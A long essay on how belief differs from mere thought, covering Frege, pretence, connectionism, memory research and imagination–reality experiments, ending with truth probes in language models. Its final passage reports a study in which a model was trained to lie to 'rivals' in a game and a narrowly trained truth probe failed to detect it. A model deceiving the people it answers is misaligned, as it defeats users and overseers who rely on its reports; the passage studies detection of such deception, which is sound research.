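On the map, all the mountain's distances and directions change together. The list now contradicts itself, because the mountain can't be 20 km from the river and 45 km from a coast that is only 60 km from the river. To repair it, the hiker has to work out each consequence and rewrite each sentence.

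When people learn something new, many of their other opinions seem to change without effort, which favours maps. But people also overlook consequences and end up with inconsistent beliefs, which favours sentences. David Lewis, who later argued for maps, described an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No single map can show all three, so Lewis would have needed at least two maps, with some way of choosing which to consult and of making them agree about everything else.

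Maps also make it harder to leave details unspecified. A person can believe that there are some lakes east of the mountain without any idea how many there are, but a mapmaker who draws lakes has to draw a specific number of them in specific places.

Pictures usually contain even more detail. A mental picture of her childhood home would explain how someone can count its front windows from memory, though she never counted them when she lived there. But it is hard to picture that there are no ghosts, or that the match will be off if it rains. Camp also thinks "true" applies less naturally to pictures than to maps. Since each format is good at something different, a mind might well use several.

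### The map of an invented country

These differences between formats do not separate belief from imagination. Fodor's argument applies equally to imagining, because anyone who can imagine Mengzi repudiating Gaozi can imagine the reverse. A novelist who draws a map of an invented country can use the same symbols and scale as a surveyor. When she moves a mountain, its distances from the towns change as they would on the surveyor's map. The two maps might even match line for line by coincidence.

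Although maps on paper do not differ in this way, beliefs and mere thoughts could have different formats in the mind. There is little sign that they do. People often imagine in pictures, but a mathematician can suppose there is a largest prime without picturing anything. Mill remembered Lafayette in pictures, much as he imagined Falstaff.

Separate formats for belief and imagination would also be inconvenient. A hiker who imagines taking another route has to combine what she imagines with what she believes about the ground. If she later found that the route exists, she would have to translate what she had imagined into the format for beliefs. The child at the pretend tea party applies what she knows about real liquids to pretend tea, which is much easier if she represents both in the same way.

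### A tag saying "real"

A label would not be enough to distinguish beliefs from mere thoughts in the same format, because a mere thought could carry the label too. A surveyor could print "real" in the corner of his map, but a novelist could also print it on a map of an imaginary place, as part of the fiction.

Gottlob Frege's distinction between a content and its assertion explains why such a label fails. In 1879 he introduced a notation in which a horizontal line presents a content and a short vertical stroke at its left end asserts it. One of his examples, in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1960), is that unlike magnetic poles attract one another. The vertical stroke expresses the writer's judgement that they do, and without it the writer only presents the idea to the reader, who may draw conclusions from it to test whether it is correct.

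Peter Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, named this "the Frege point": a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it. He supported it with the kind of argument that logicians call *modus ponens*, for example:

1. If the door is locked, the cleaner can't get in.
2. The door is locked.
3. So the cleaner can't get in.

Someone who says only "If the door is locked, the cleaner can't get in" hasn't asserted that the door is locked. Yet if we add the premise "The door is locked" and conclude that the cleaner can't get in, "the door is locked" must mean the same in both premises, or the conclusion would not follow. Asserting the sentence therefore adds nothing to its content. Adding "it is true that" doesn't make it an assertion either, because someone can say "If it is true that the door is locked, the cleaner can't get in" without being committed to the door being locked.

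Frege at first made the mistake of treating his assertion sign as a predicate. He imagined a language whose only predicate is "is a fact", so that its speakers would say "The violent death of Archimedes at the capture of Syracuse is a fact", and he thought his sign worked like that predicate. But people can say "If the violent death of Archimedes is a fact ..." without asserting that it is one. Geach reports that Frege later stopped treating the sign as a predicate of any kind.

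Geach applied the same test to the word "exists". Someone who says "If there are canals on Mars, Mars is inhabited" has not said that there are canals. Brentano was therefore right that adding existence to a thought doesn't turn it into a judgement. But Geach thought Brentano was wrong to conclude that "exists" adds nothing. The word "goat-stag" by itself is neither true nor false, whereas "there is a goat-stag" is false, whether or not anyone asserts it.

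A few phrases are harder to use without asserting something. Anyone who asks "Is Jim aware of the fact that his wife is deceiving him?" asserts that she is. But a novelist can write even this question without making any claim about a real Jim.

If a mental tag only *means* that something is real, it is just more content, which a person can imagine along with the rest.

### Leslie's quotation marks

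A mark might work better if it did something other than add content. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, proposed such a mark to explain how a child can pretend that a banana is a telephone. If she stored "this banana is a telephone" with the rest of her information, each pretence would make her knowledge of bananas and telephones less reliable. Leslie suggested that the child instead copies her representation of the banana and puts the copy inside the mental equivalent of quotation marks. She can then change the copy to "this banana is a telephone", while the original still guides what she does with real bananas.

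The child uses the same mental code and rules of inference inside the quotation marks as outside. But Leslie added a rule that whatever the child infers from something in quotation marks must stay in quotation marks. So when she pretends to spill tea, she does not conclude that the table is really wet.

On Leslie's account, only pretence is marked, so a representation counts as a belief unless something sets it apart. When discussing Spinoza's example of the boy and the winged horse, Geach considered the similar idea that we assert every thought we have unless it is only part of a larger thought. He called this a "neat solution" but didn't insist on it.

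Losing a mark would cause different errors depending on whether the mind marks pretences or beliefs. If it marks pretences, as Leslie proposed, a child who lost a mark would start to believe that the banana was a telephone. If it marks beliefs as real, she would stop believing something she knew. Psychologists could look for either error, much as Nadarevic and Erdfelder tested whether people mark only false statements in memory.

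But Leslie's quotation marks are signs of pretence only because of how the mind treats the representations inside them. A library might put red dots on the books that nobody may borrow. The dots mean this because the librarians refuse to lend those books, and if they started lending only books with red dots, the dots would mean the opposite. Imagine a child who has quotation marks around everything she believes and none around what she pretends, but whose mind treats marked representations as Leslie's child treats unmarked ones, and vice versa. She would talk, play and reason as other children do, and it would be absurd to say that she really believes the banana is a telephone merely because that representation is unmarked.

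Leslie described his quotation marks by what they do, which is to cut a representation off from its "normal input-output relations". Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, therefore call them "simply a notational variant" of Nichols and Stich's separate box for pretence. In both theories, the mind keeps some representations from having the effects that beliefs have.

The Frege point doesn't count against a tag of this kind, because the tag isn't part of what the person thinks. But the tag separates belief from pretence only because some mechanism treats tagged representations differently, so the difference is again one of functional role. The tag would be how one kind of mind gives its representations their roles, and another kind of mind could have beliefs without any tags. It would still be worth finding, and might explain how people can tell, without checking anything, that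 they are remembering and not making something up.

A representation's format depends partly on how it is used. Camp points out that to identify a format, we have to know how the system's users read and change the marks as well as what the marks look like. For example, a machine could read the same grid of ones and zeros as a map of where trees are or as a list of numbers.

### Knowledge spread across a network

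A list has a separate sentence for each belief, but a map does not. When the hiker moved the mountain on the map, she changed its distance from both the river and the coast in one step. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) described a kind of system in which beliefs are even harder to separate from one another, and argued that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs.

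They began with the ordinary assumption that beliefs are separate states. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he relied on what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both.

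Ramsey, Stich and Garon then built Network A, a small artificial neural network made of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. It had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. They gave it 16 statements coded as ones and zeros, including "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". A standard training procedure adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. Its output was also correct for two statements it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

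The network had only four middle units for 16 statements, so each statement could not have its own unit. Each answer depended on many connections, each of which helped with many answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether the network had used its information about dogs' fur to answer a question about fish. They trained another network, B, on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of these differences was *the* belief that fish have eggs. The networks also shared no feature of their units and connections that one could identify as the belief that dogs have fur.

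The conclusion depends on human memory working like Network A, and Ramsey and colleagues took no view on whether it does. They expected that Fodor might accept their argument but conclude that, because people have separate beliefs, human memory doesn't work this way. Henry's case gives that reply some support, because he remembers where the keys are as soon as someone tells him, whereas Network A would need retraining to learn one more fact.

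Another reply is that such networks may store beliefs separately in a way nobody has noticed. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, and someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one. Researchers have since looked inside much larger networks, including language models, for patterns that track truth.

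Other critics identified the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity that this statement produces in the network's middle units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these patterns come and go, whereas people can keep believing for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The critics could say that the lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the same connections underlie all the network's dispositions, so we still couldn't say that one belief had led Clouseau to his conclusion while another had played no part.

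Dispositionalists such as Schwitzgebel may not mind this. On their view, Henry believes that the keys are in the refrigerator if he has the right dispositions, however his brain stores the information. They could try to settle Clouseau's case by asking what he would have concluded if he hadn't known about the hotel, but that test doesn't always work. For example, Alice goes to her office to talk to her research assistant, but she also wants to send some emails from there and would have gone for that reason alone. She would have gone even if she hadn't wanted to talk to her assistant, so the test can't show that talking to the assistant was her actual reason.

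A better answer is that stored beliefs could share connections while active thoughts occur one at a time. If Clouseau recalls that the hotel is closed, and this thought leads him to conclude that the butler is lying, then he relied on his belief about the hotel. Nothing similar can happen in Network A because it answers each question in a single pass. This answer works less well for conclusions that people reach without intermediate thoughts, and there may sometimes be no fact about which belief was responsible for those.

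The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up much of what common sense says about beliefs without denying that they exist. Ramsey and colleagues objected that, by this standard, chemists should have kept phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, and said that it was really oxygen. But they admitted that no general rule settles when a theory is so mistaken that the things it describes don't exist. Early astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets they described did exist. Giving up the assumption that we store each belief separately seems more like correcting a mistake about planets than abandoning phlogiston, because people could still remember things, reason from them and be wrong about them.

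Even if Network A did store each statement separately, it would be hard to say that it believes anything. Ramsey and colleagues read an output near 1 as "true" and an output near 0 as "false", but they could just as easily have trained it the other way round. Suppose the output controlled a machine that put flea powder on any animal for which "has fleas" got a high number. Dogs and cats would get the powder and fish would not. There would then be at least some reason to say that a high output amounts to taking the statement to be true.

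## How remembering is told apart from imagining

Mill compared remembering with imagining by observing his own mind. Philosophers and psychologists have since studied how memories come about and when people mistake imagined events for real ones, and have found better examples than Lafayette and Falstaff. Their work also tests the last proposal, that a belief differs from a mere thought in its causal history.

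### The surroundings of a memory

Bain had already looked beyond the remembered scene to the links between a real event and what came before and after it. He added that every sensation comes with "collaterals", the other things a person feels and notices at the time. Things a person makes up have collaterals too, but different ones. He also thought that the change from one real state to the next, such as from thirst to relief, was unlike anything in imagination. Another person's thirst isn't part of a man's own series of such changes, because he only infers it from her words and expressions.

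Bain knew that these marks can mislead, since a man may imagine a false event along with all its surroundings.

James thought that a person who remembers an event thinks of it along with its date and the events around it, and places it in her own past. But she can also imagine all of that. He concluded that what she remembers is "only an object imagined in the past" that she also believes in. This is Mill's position, except that James counted belief as an emotion.

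Brain research gives Bain some support. *Defining imagination* (2026) reports that two areas that deal with context, the parahippocampal cortex and the retrosplenial complex, respond more strongly when people remember events than when they imagine future ones. The front of the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex respond more strongly to imagining, perhaps because a new event takes more work to construct. But these studies compare the past with the future as well as the real with the imagined. People also believe that many of the future events they imagine will happen, such as next week's visit to the dentist, so the difference in activity may have nothing to do with belief.

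### The painter

A perfect forgery may match a genuine banknote in every detail, and it is a forgery only because of who printed it. In 1966 the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed that memories are like banknotes in this respect. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, summarise their theory roughly as follows. A person remembers an event if and only if:

1. he now represents the event;
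2. he experienced it when it took place;
3. his experience caused his present representation, by way of a memory trace.

Michaelian and Robins explain the third condition with an invented character, Roger, who goes to a magic show and later has an accident that erases all memory of his past. He then makes up stories about his life, and one of them happens to match the show in every detail. Roger meets the first two conditions, but he is not remembering, because the show did not cause the story.

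Some causes are of the wrong kind for remembering. Suppose that before the accident Roger told his friend Lane about the show, and that Lane now tells him about it. The show helped cause what Roger now pictures, but he has relearned the facts and does not remember them. Martin and Deutscher therefore required a memory trace, a state that the experience left inside him and that carries its content, somewhat as the groove of a record carries music. Lane's hints may still help Roger to remember, provided that a trace also helps cause what he pictures.

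Martin and Deutscher left belief out of their conditions for remembering, and they used an example to justify this. Someone asks a painter for an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard with a particular house and people in particular clothes, and sincerely thinks he has invented it all. His parents recognise it as a farm he saw once as a child, and the likeness is too close to be an accident. Martin and Deutscher concluded that he is remembering the farm, although he does not believe he ever saw it.

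If they are right, Mill was wrong to say that belief distinguishes memory from imagination. The philosopher Dorothea Debus replies that the painter only seems to have a memory. In her view, people who really remember something are disposed to take it into account when they judge what happened in the past, and the painter is not. Michaelian and Robins object that this condition fits memory for experienced events but not memory in general, since it would make remembering a fact a radically different kind of thing from remembering an event.

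In ordinary usage, it sounds odd to say that the painter remembers the farm, but quite natural to say that he is painting it from memory. He does not remember it in Mill's sense, because Mill was asking about people who recognise an event as something that happened to them.

A thought's causal history may well distinguish a memory from a lucky invention, but it does not settle whether the person believes the thought or merely has it. The painter's picture comes from a real farm, yet he thinks he invented it. If Roger trusts his made-up story about the show, he believes something that no experience of the show produced.

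### Memories that people have stopped believing

The psychologist Jean Piaget could picture a man trying to snatch him, aged two, from his pram, and the scratches on his nurse's face after she fought the man off. When Piaget was about fifteen, the nurse wrote to his parents confessing that she had invented the attack. He stopped believing in it, but as an adult he could still picture the scene clearly.

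Vivid memories of events that people no longer believe happened to them are fairly common. Mazzoni, Scoboria and Harvey (2010), in *Nonbelieved Memories*, found that about 20% of the people they first surveyed had at least one. These people's ratings suggest that such memories resemble believed ones in most respects, though the emotions in them are more negative. Otgaar, Scoboria and Mazzoni (2014), in *On the Existence and Implications of Nonbelieved Memories*, also review experiments that produced such memories. An experimenter can persuade people that they had some experience as children and later admit that it was false, and some of them go on "remembering" it.

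At fourteen and at sixteen, Piaget had much the same picture of the same event, with himself in it, but he believed in it only at fourteen. This supports Mill's claim that belief is not a difference between ideas. It is a better comparison for Mill's purpose than Lafayette and Falstaff, because those two men are so unlike each other.

Nonbelieved memories count against Russell's view that a special feeling of memory turns a set of images into a belief about the past, because people who have them seem to keep the feeling and lose the belief. They also count against Mill's further claim that belief is all that separates memory from imagination. Piaget no longer believed in the attack on his pram, but it still did not seem to him like something he was making up.

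The evidence is less clear for many people in these surveys. According to *Sub-types of nonbelieved memories reveal differential outcomes of challenges to memories*, people rate their belief in such memories lower than their recollection of them, but the average gap is too small to suggest that everyone has stopped believing them completely, and some may only doubt them.

A patient known as R.B., whom Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols described in 2012, had the opposite experience. After an accident he could recall scenes from his life, but they did not feel like his own. He nevertheless said that he had never really doubted they were part of his life, perhaps because they fitted into a continuous pattern leading up to the present. His account strongly supports Bain's view.

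| | Did the experience produce the thought? | Does it feel like remembering? | Does the person believe it happened to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piaget at fourteen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Piaget as an adult | No | Yes | No |
| The painter | Yes | No | No |
| R.B. | Yes | Not fully | Yes |

The answers about belief do not follow the answers in either of the other columns.

### Remembering as a kind of imagining

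Some philosophers now deny that a memory needs any causal link to the remembered event. Their argument starts from the idea, long accepted by psychologists, that people partly rebuild an event each time they remember it rather than simply replaying a recording.

Suppose the woman on the train locks her door every morning. Her picture of the key turning draws on hundreds of mornings, and the click she now hears in her head may come from last Tuesday. Michaelian and Robins point out that many experiences can shape one trace and that many traces can contribute to one memory. An accurate memory might therefore take most of its content from the remembered event, or a little, or perhaps none. If the same process produces the memory in each case, there seems to be no reason to call only the first two remembering.

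Michaelian concludes that remembering an event is just imagining it as part of one's past, using a system that does this reliably. Felipe De Brigard similarly treats memory for events as one way of thinking about what might have happened. Both can cite much research suggesting that people use the same mental system to remember the past and imagine the future. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* defends a causal theory of memory against the objection that many experiences shape each memory trace.

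The argument from a shared process is not conclusive. The same press can print a newspaper and a novel, but it still matters to readers whether a reporter saw what the newspaper describes. If a court asked the woman whether she remembered locking her door *this* morning, it would want to know whether her answer drew on anything from this morning. She might not be able to tell, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that people know their own memories by looking inward.

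Mill's question remains even if Michaelian is right. The woman who remembers locking her door and the woman who idly imagines having done so would both be imagining an event in their own past, but only the first would believe that it happened. Michaelian's theory makes the two states more alike than the causal theory does, so belief must account for more of the difference between them.

Jordi Fernández offers a compromise that resembles Lewis's treatment of belief. He defines memories by their typical role, which is to result from past experience and lead to belief, so a particular memory need not do either. Piaget's picture of the kidnapper could then count as an unusual memory, but because the definition mentions belief, it cannot help to explain belief.

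### Detail and effort

If the woman on the train wonders whether she really locked the door, she has to decide whether she remembers locking it or only imagined doing so. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called this kind of judgement "reality monitoring". *The Generative Adversarial Brain* distinguishes it from reality testing, in which a person sorts what she is now perceiving from what she is now imagining.

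In Johnson's theory, as *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* (2023) describes it, people work out where a memory came from using several clues, because memories aren't labelled with their source. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. So if the woman recalls how stiff the lock was and who was passing in the street, she will probably conclude that she locked the door. If she mainly recalls planning to lock it, she may go back and check.

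The theory predicts that people will mistake an imagined event for a real one when it has the marks of one. In a 1979 experiment, Johnson, Raye and colleagues showed people pictures several times and also asked them to imagine the pictures. The more often people had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it. The effect was larger in people with good visual imaginations, presumably because their images left behind more of the detail that usually comes from seeing.

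Imagining a childhood event can also make people more confident that it happened. In 1996 Maryanne Garry, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them before the age of ten. Two weeks later they had some of them imagine particular events, such as tripping and breaking a window with one hand, and then asked everyone again. For the broken window, 24% of those who had imagined it became more confident, compared with 12% of those who had not. Much of the 12% is probably due to people who started with a very low rating and had little room to change it except upwards, but that does not explain why the figure was twice as high among those who had imagined the event. An obvious explanation is that the scene came to mind more easily and in more detail the second time, and they took this as a sign that it was real.

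James Mill's liar, who comes to believe his own story by telling it often, fits this account well.

### Stripes in the noise

The best evidence about how people make such judgements comes from experiments on reality testing. In 1910 the American psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall, and secretly projected faint pictures of those objects there. All of them mistook the pictures for products of their own imagination.

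Perky's experiment is hard to repeat, because once people realise that real pictures may appear, they start looking for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by surprising each person only once. They recruited 400 people online and kept 272; most of those excluded could not see the stimuli well enough. Each person watched flickering noise on a screen, imagined stripes tilted to the left or right, and rated how vivid the stripes were from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise until they were just visible. They tilted the same way as the imagined stripes for 146 people and the opposite way for 126. Dijkstra and Fleming then asked whether there had really been stripes on the screen.

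They compared three hypotheses. If the brain keeps imagined and perceived signals apart, it should make no difference whether the tilts match. If it discounts whatever the person means to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people should notice matching stripes *less* often. But if it adds the two signals together and calls the result real when it is strong enough, people should notice matching stripes *more* often. In this last model, a person judges that the stripes are real if

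*V* + *αX* > *T*

where *V* is the strength of the imagined signal, *X* is the strength of the signal from the screen, *α* is the weight that the screen's signal gets, and *T* is the threshold. Dijkstra and Fleming set *T* at 2.5 in their simulations. Suppose that *α* is 1, that a woman's imagined stripes have a strength of 2, and that matching stripes on the screen add 1. The total is 3, so she says that the stripes are real, though neither signal would have been enough alone. Someone whose imagined stripes reached 2.7 would say the same with nothing on the screen.

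The results fitted this model. When the tilts matched, 41% of people said the stripes were real, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. In the matching group, people who said "real" rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than those who said "imagined" did (3.12 on average against 2.16). The real stripes seem to have strengthened what people took to be their imagination.

These people may have rated the real stripes by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment with 339 people in which no stripes ever appeared. About 40 of them said there had been real stripes on the last trial, and they again gave higher vividness ratings than the others (2.8 against 2.29).

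One result is hard to explain if everyone uses the same threshold, because people with vivid imaginations should then say "real" more often in both experiments. They did when the screen was blank. But when matching stripes were present, the people who wrongly called them imaginary had given higher vividness ratings on the earlier trials than those who correctly called them real (2.48 against 2.11). Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imaginers find it harder to set a threshold that separates imagination from perception. If so, the threshold differs between people, and the experiments do not show what sets it.

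How much evidence people need before they call a picture real may also depend on the situation. In 1910 people did not expect hidden projectors, so Perky's participants may have needed much stronger evidence. Dijkstra and Fleming offer this as one possible reason why their result was the opposite of Perky's. Another is that Perky tested too few people.

### A reality signal in the brain

Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, used a brain scanner to look for the combined signal. The 26 participants again imagined tilted stripes while they watched noise, but this time they knew that real stripes might appear, which happened on half of the trials. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, when people imagined the pattern they were looking for, they were more likely to report seeing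 it, even if it was not there.

Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area behind the temples, rose with the combined strength of what people saw and imagined. It also predicted on individual trials when they would confuse the two. Other areas, including the anterior insula, seemed to turn this graded signal into a yes-or-no judgement about whether something was real. The researchers have not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real, so the signal might accompany the judgement without causing it.

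Recent work suggests why the brain has to solve this problem. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, discuss recordings from single cells in people's brains. Many of the cells that respond to seeing an object respond in the same way when the person imagines it, so imagining and perceiving share much of their format. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that this is efficient. Someone who wonders whether a new sofa will fit through the door can use what she has learned from seeing objects turn, whereas a separate system for imagination would need its own copy of that knowledge. But because the format is shared, she also needs some way of knowing that the sofa is not already in the house.

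They doubt that any single clue is enough. Imagination usually leaves out detail, but it does not have to. People usually control what they imagine, but some images come to mind involuntarily, and people also control what they attend to when they perceive. The brain probably combines several clues and changes how much each one counts depending on the task. Dijkstra told Scientific American that plausibility must matter too, since someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will still not think it is real.

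*Imagery* (2026) uses "strength" to mean a combination of vividness, plausibility, controllability and anything else that helps to tell images from reality. This definition is so broad that saying strength separates the two is true but uninformative. Hume's second theory, on which belief is whatever vivacity makes people assent, ran the same risk. Dijkstra and Fleming tested a better claim, because it was about how vivid the stripes seemed and could have turned out false.

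These findings also bear on the difference between a sensation and an idea, which both Mills took to be ultimate. If the threshold model is right, people tell sensations from ideas partly by degree and can mistake one for the other. The difference may still seem simple to them, but psychologists have begun to analyse it.

### Mill's regress

The threshold model avoids the circularity that Mill alleged in attempts to recognise sensations by what accompanies them, because the brain could respond to the strength of a signal without first classifying anything as real. It could respond in the same way to the amount of detail in a memory and to the traces of effort in it.

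Mill could still ask how the brain came to treat strong signals as real. Evolution may have built it that way. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* suggests that the brain might instead learn to tell real signals from imagined ones, as a kind of artificial network does with pictures. One part of the network makes up pictures, and another learns to tell them from real photographs because the training procedure corrects it according to where each picture came from. In a brain, the wiring might supply the correction, since signals from the eyes and memory arrive by different routes. This is speculative, but it shows that a system could learn the difference without already having beliefs about which signals are real.

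Judging plausibility, by contrast, depends on existing beliefs. To rule out the pink elephant, a person has to rely on what she already believes about elephants, and Perky's participants relied on what they believed about walls. This dependence would be an objection to a definition of belief, though not to an explanation of how people form one belief with the help of others. Johnson's theory would face the same objection if we read it as a definition, because concluding from the clues that an event was real already involves believing that it was.

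### The judgement and what leads to it

The threshold model explains when people judge that the stripes are real, but it explains little about what that judgement is. Similarly, the rule that juries must be sure beyond reasonable doubt helps to explain when they convict, but not what a conviction is. To explain that, we have to mention what follows from a conviction, such as the sentence and the criminal record.

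Belief must involve more than a signal passing the threshold. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) note in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* that in a lucid dream everything can feel real while the dreamer knows it isn't. Her signals are presumably strong enough to pass the threshold, yet she does not believe what they present, just as Mill's observer does not believe that the house in the telescope is near. The threshold may therefore determine only whether something *seems* real.

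The experiments on stripes also concern what is in front of a person now, whereas the woman on the train is thinking about this morning. Her mental picture of the lock is faint, as most memories are, and she would be alarmed if it became strong enough to be mistaken for seeing her front door. Her belief that she locked it therefore cannot come from a signal strong enough to make the lock seem present. Johnson's clues are better candidates for the source of her belief, but they too are only what leads her to it, not the belief itself.

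Functionalists can say that the woman has concluded from these clues that she locked the door if the resulting brain state affects what she says, infers and does. A signal or mental tag without such effects would not be a belief, even if it let a scientist tell her memories from her daydreams.

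## What would count as a belief inside a language model

Researchers can record every signal inside a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, then change it and run the program again. Neuroscientists can measure only a small part of what happens in a person's brain while she remembers locking her door. A language model takes a text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations. It then recalculates the list in a series of steps, called layers, that bring in information from earlier words. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations for each word in every layer.

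Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think a model may well mark statements internally as true or false, because tracking truth would help it predict text. If it does, someone who knew where to look could read the mark from the model's activations.

### Reading truth from activations

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a small separate program. Researchers run a model on many statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at the end of each one. They then search for a set of weights, one per activation, that makes the weighted sum high for true statements and low for false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula:

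*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here the *h*s are the activations minus their averages over the training statements, the *w*s are the weights, and *p* is the probability that the statement is true. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model had only three activations per word, and the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. If the statement about Paris produces the activations 2, −1 and 0.5, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and *p* is about 0.75. If "The city of Paris is in Japan" produces −1, 1 and 1, the sum is −0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.9, and *p* is about 0.29. The probe therefore classifies the first as true and the second as false. The 0.75 is the probe's estimate and may not match any confidence the model has.

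We can also think of the activations as coordinates in a space. The weights then define a direction in that space, which researchers call a truth direction.

Researchers often score a probe by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this score to check whether probes create the pattern they are meant to detect. Four kinds of probe all scored 1 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced its learned weights with random numbers.

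The first truth probes date from 2022 to 2024. Collin Burns and colleagues trained one without labelled statements, by requiring its answers to be consistent with one another. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on labelled statements, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found linear probes that worked across several topics. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Penguins can fly" but nothing like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so it had probably been detecting something other than truth.

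The failures were partly due to the models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, an older model, but succeeded on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The standard for success was low, though, since a probe only had to do better than chance.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

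These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to ask what a probe would have to find for us to call it a belief. They propose four conditions, each of which a signal can meet to varying degrees.

The first requirement is accuracy. The signal should mostly mark true statements as true on subjects where we expect the model to be right, such as the locations of cities but not the future of the economy. This requirement comes from interpretationism. Davidson held that we can't begin to make sense of a stranger's words without assuming she is right about obvious things, like whether it is raining. True beliefs would also help explain why the model performs so well.

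The signal should also be coherent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as very likely, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as very unlikely, and it should rate "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as equally likely. Herrmann and Levinstein draw here on the tradition of Ramsey, in which a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and again on Davidson, who thought that states that didn't fit together would not be beliefs.

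Uniformity means that the same method of reading the signal works for every topic. Herrmann and Levinstein require this mainly for practical reasons, because they want to discover what a model believes about questions whose answers nobody knows. They admit that the requirement goes against the spirit of theories on which belief needs no internal representation. The requirement fits better with the idea of a mental tag that can mark any content as believed.

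Finally, the model must use the signal in producing its output. This condition comes from decision theory and from the ordinary view that beliefs guide action. Bain went further and held that belief consists entirely in guiding action. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers could shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction associated with falsehood. If the model then recommended the newspaper, they would have some evidence that it had been using the signal.

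A signal could meet the first three conditions without being a belief. Suppose a man's pupils widen slightly whenever he hears a statement he thinks is true. A researcher who measured them could read his opinions accurately, coherently and on every subject. But if nothing he says or does depends on his pupils, their width is only a sign of what he believes. Similarly, a probe might read a by-product of a model's calculations that has no effect on its answers.

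A probe might also detect a property that merely coincides with truth. Researchers can train probes only on settled facts, most of which are widely believed and easy to look up. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the property "sentence is believed by most Westerners" would be coherent too.

The condition about use is the most important and the least precise. Herrmann and Levinstein say the model must use the signal "in a role appropriate for belief", which leaves open what that role is. Lewis's method could in principle describe the role without mentioning belief, but nobody has written out the platitudes for a language model.

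### The truth or the expected answer

Researchers would like to use truth probes to catch models that deceive people. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows that a probe may not be measuring truth if it is trained on cases where the model does as it should and then applied to cases where the model may be lying.

Jayabahu used a game in which the model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should give an ally the secret number and a rival the other number.

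| Secret number | Who asks | True answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the cases with allies, the true answer is always the one the model is supposed to give. A researcher who trains a probe on these cases to find the truth therefore uses exactly the same data as one who trains it to find the expected answer, and neither can tell from the data which of the two the probe has found. If the model always answers allies correctly, they also cannot tell whether the probe has found the truth or what the model is about to say.

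Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on cases with allies scored 0.006 on cases with rivals, meaning its readings were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true number could still be read from them. Someone with only the first probe might have wrongly concluded that the model hid or lost the truth when it lied.

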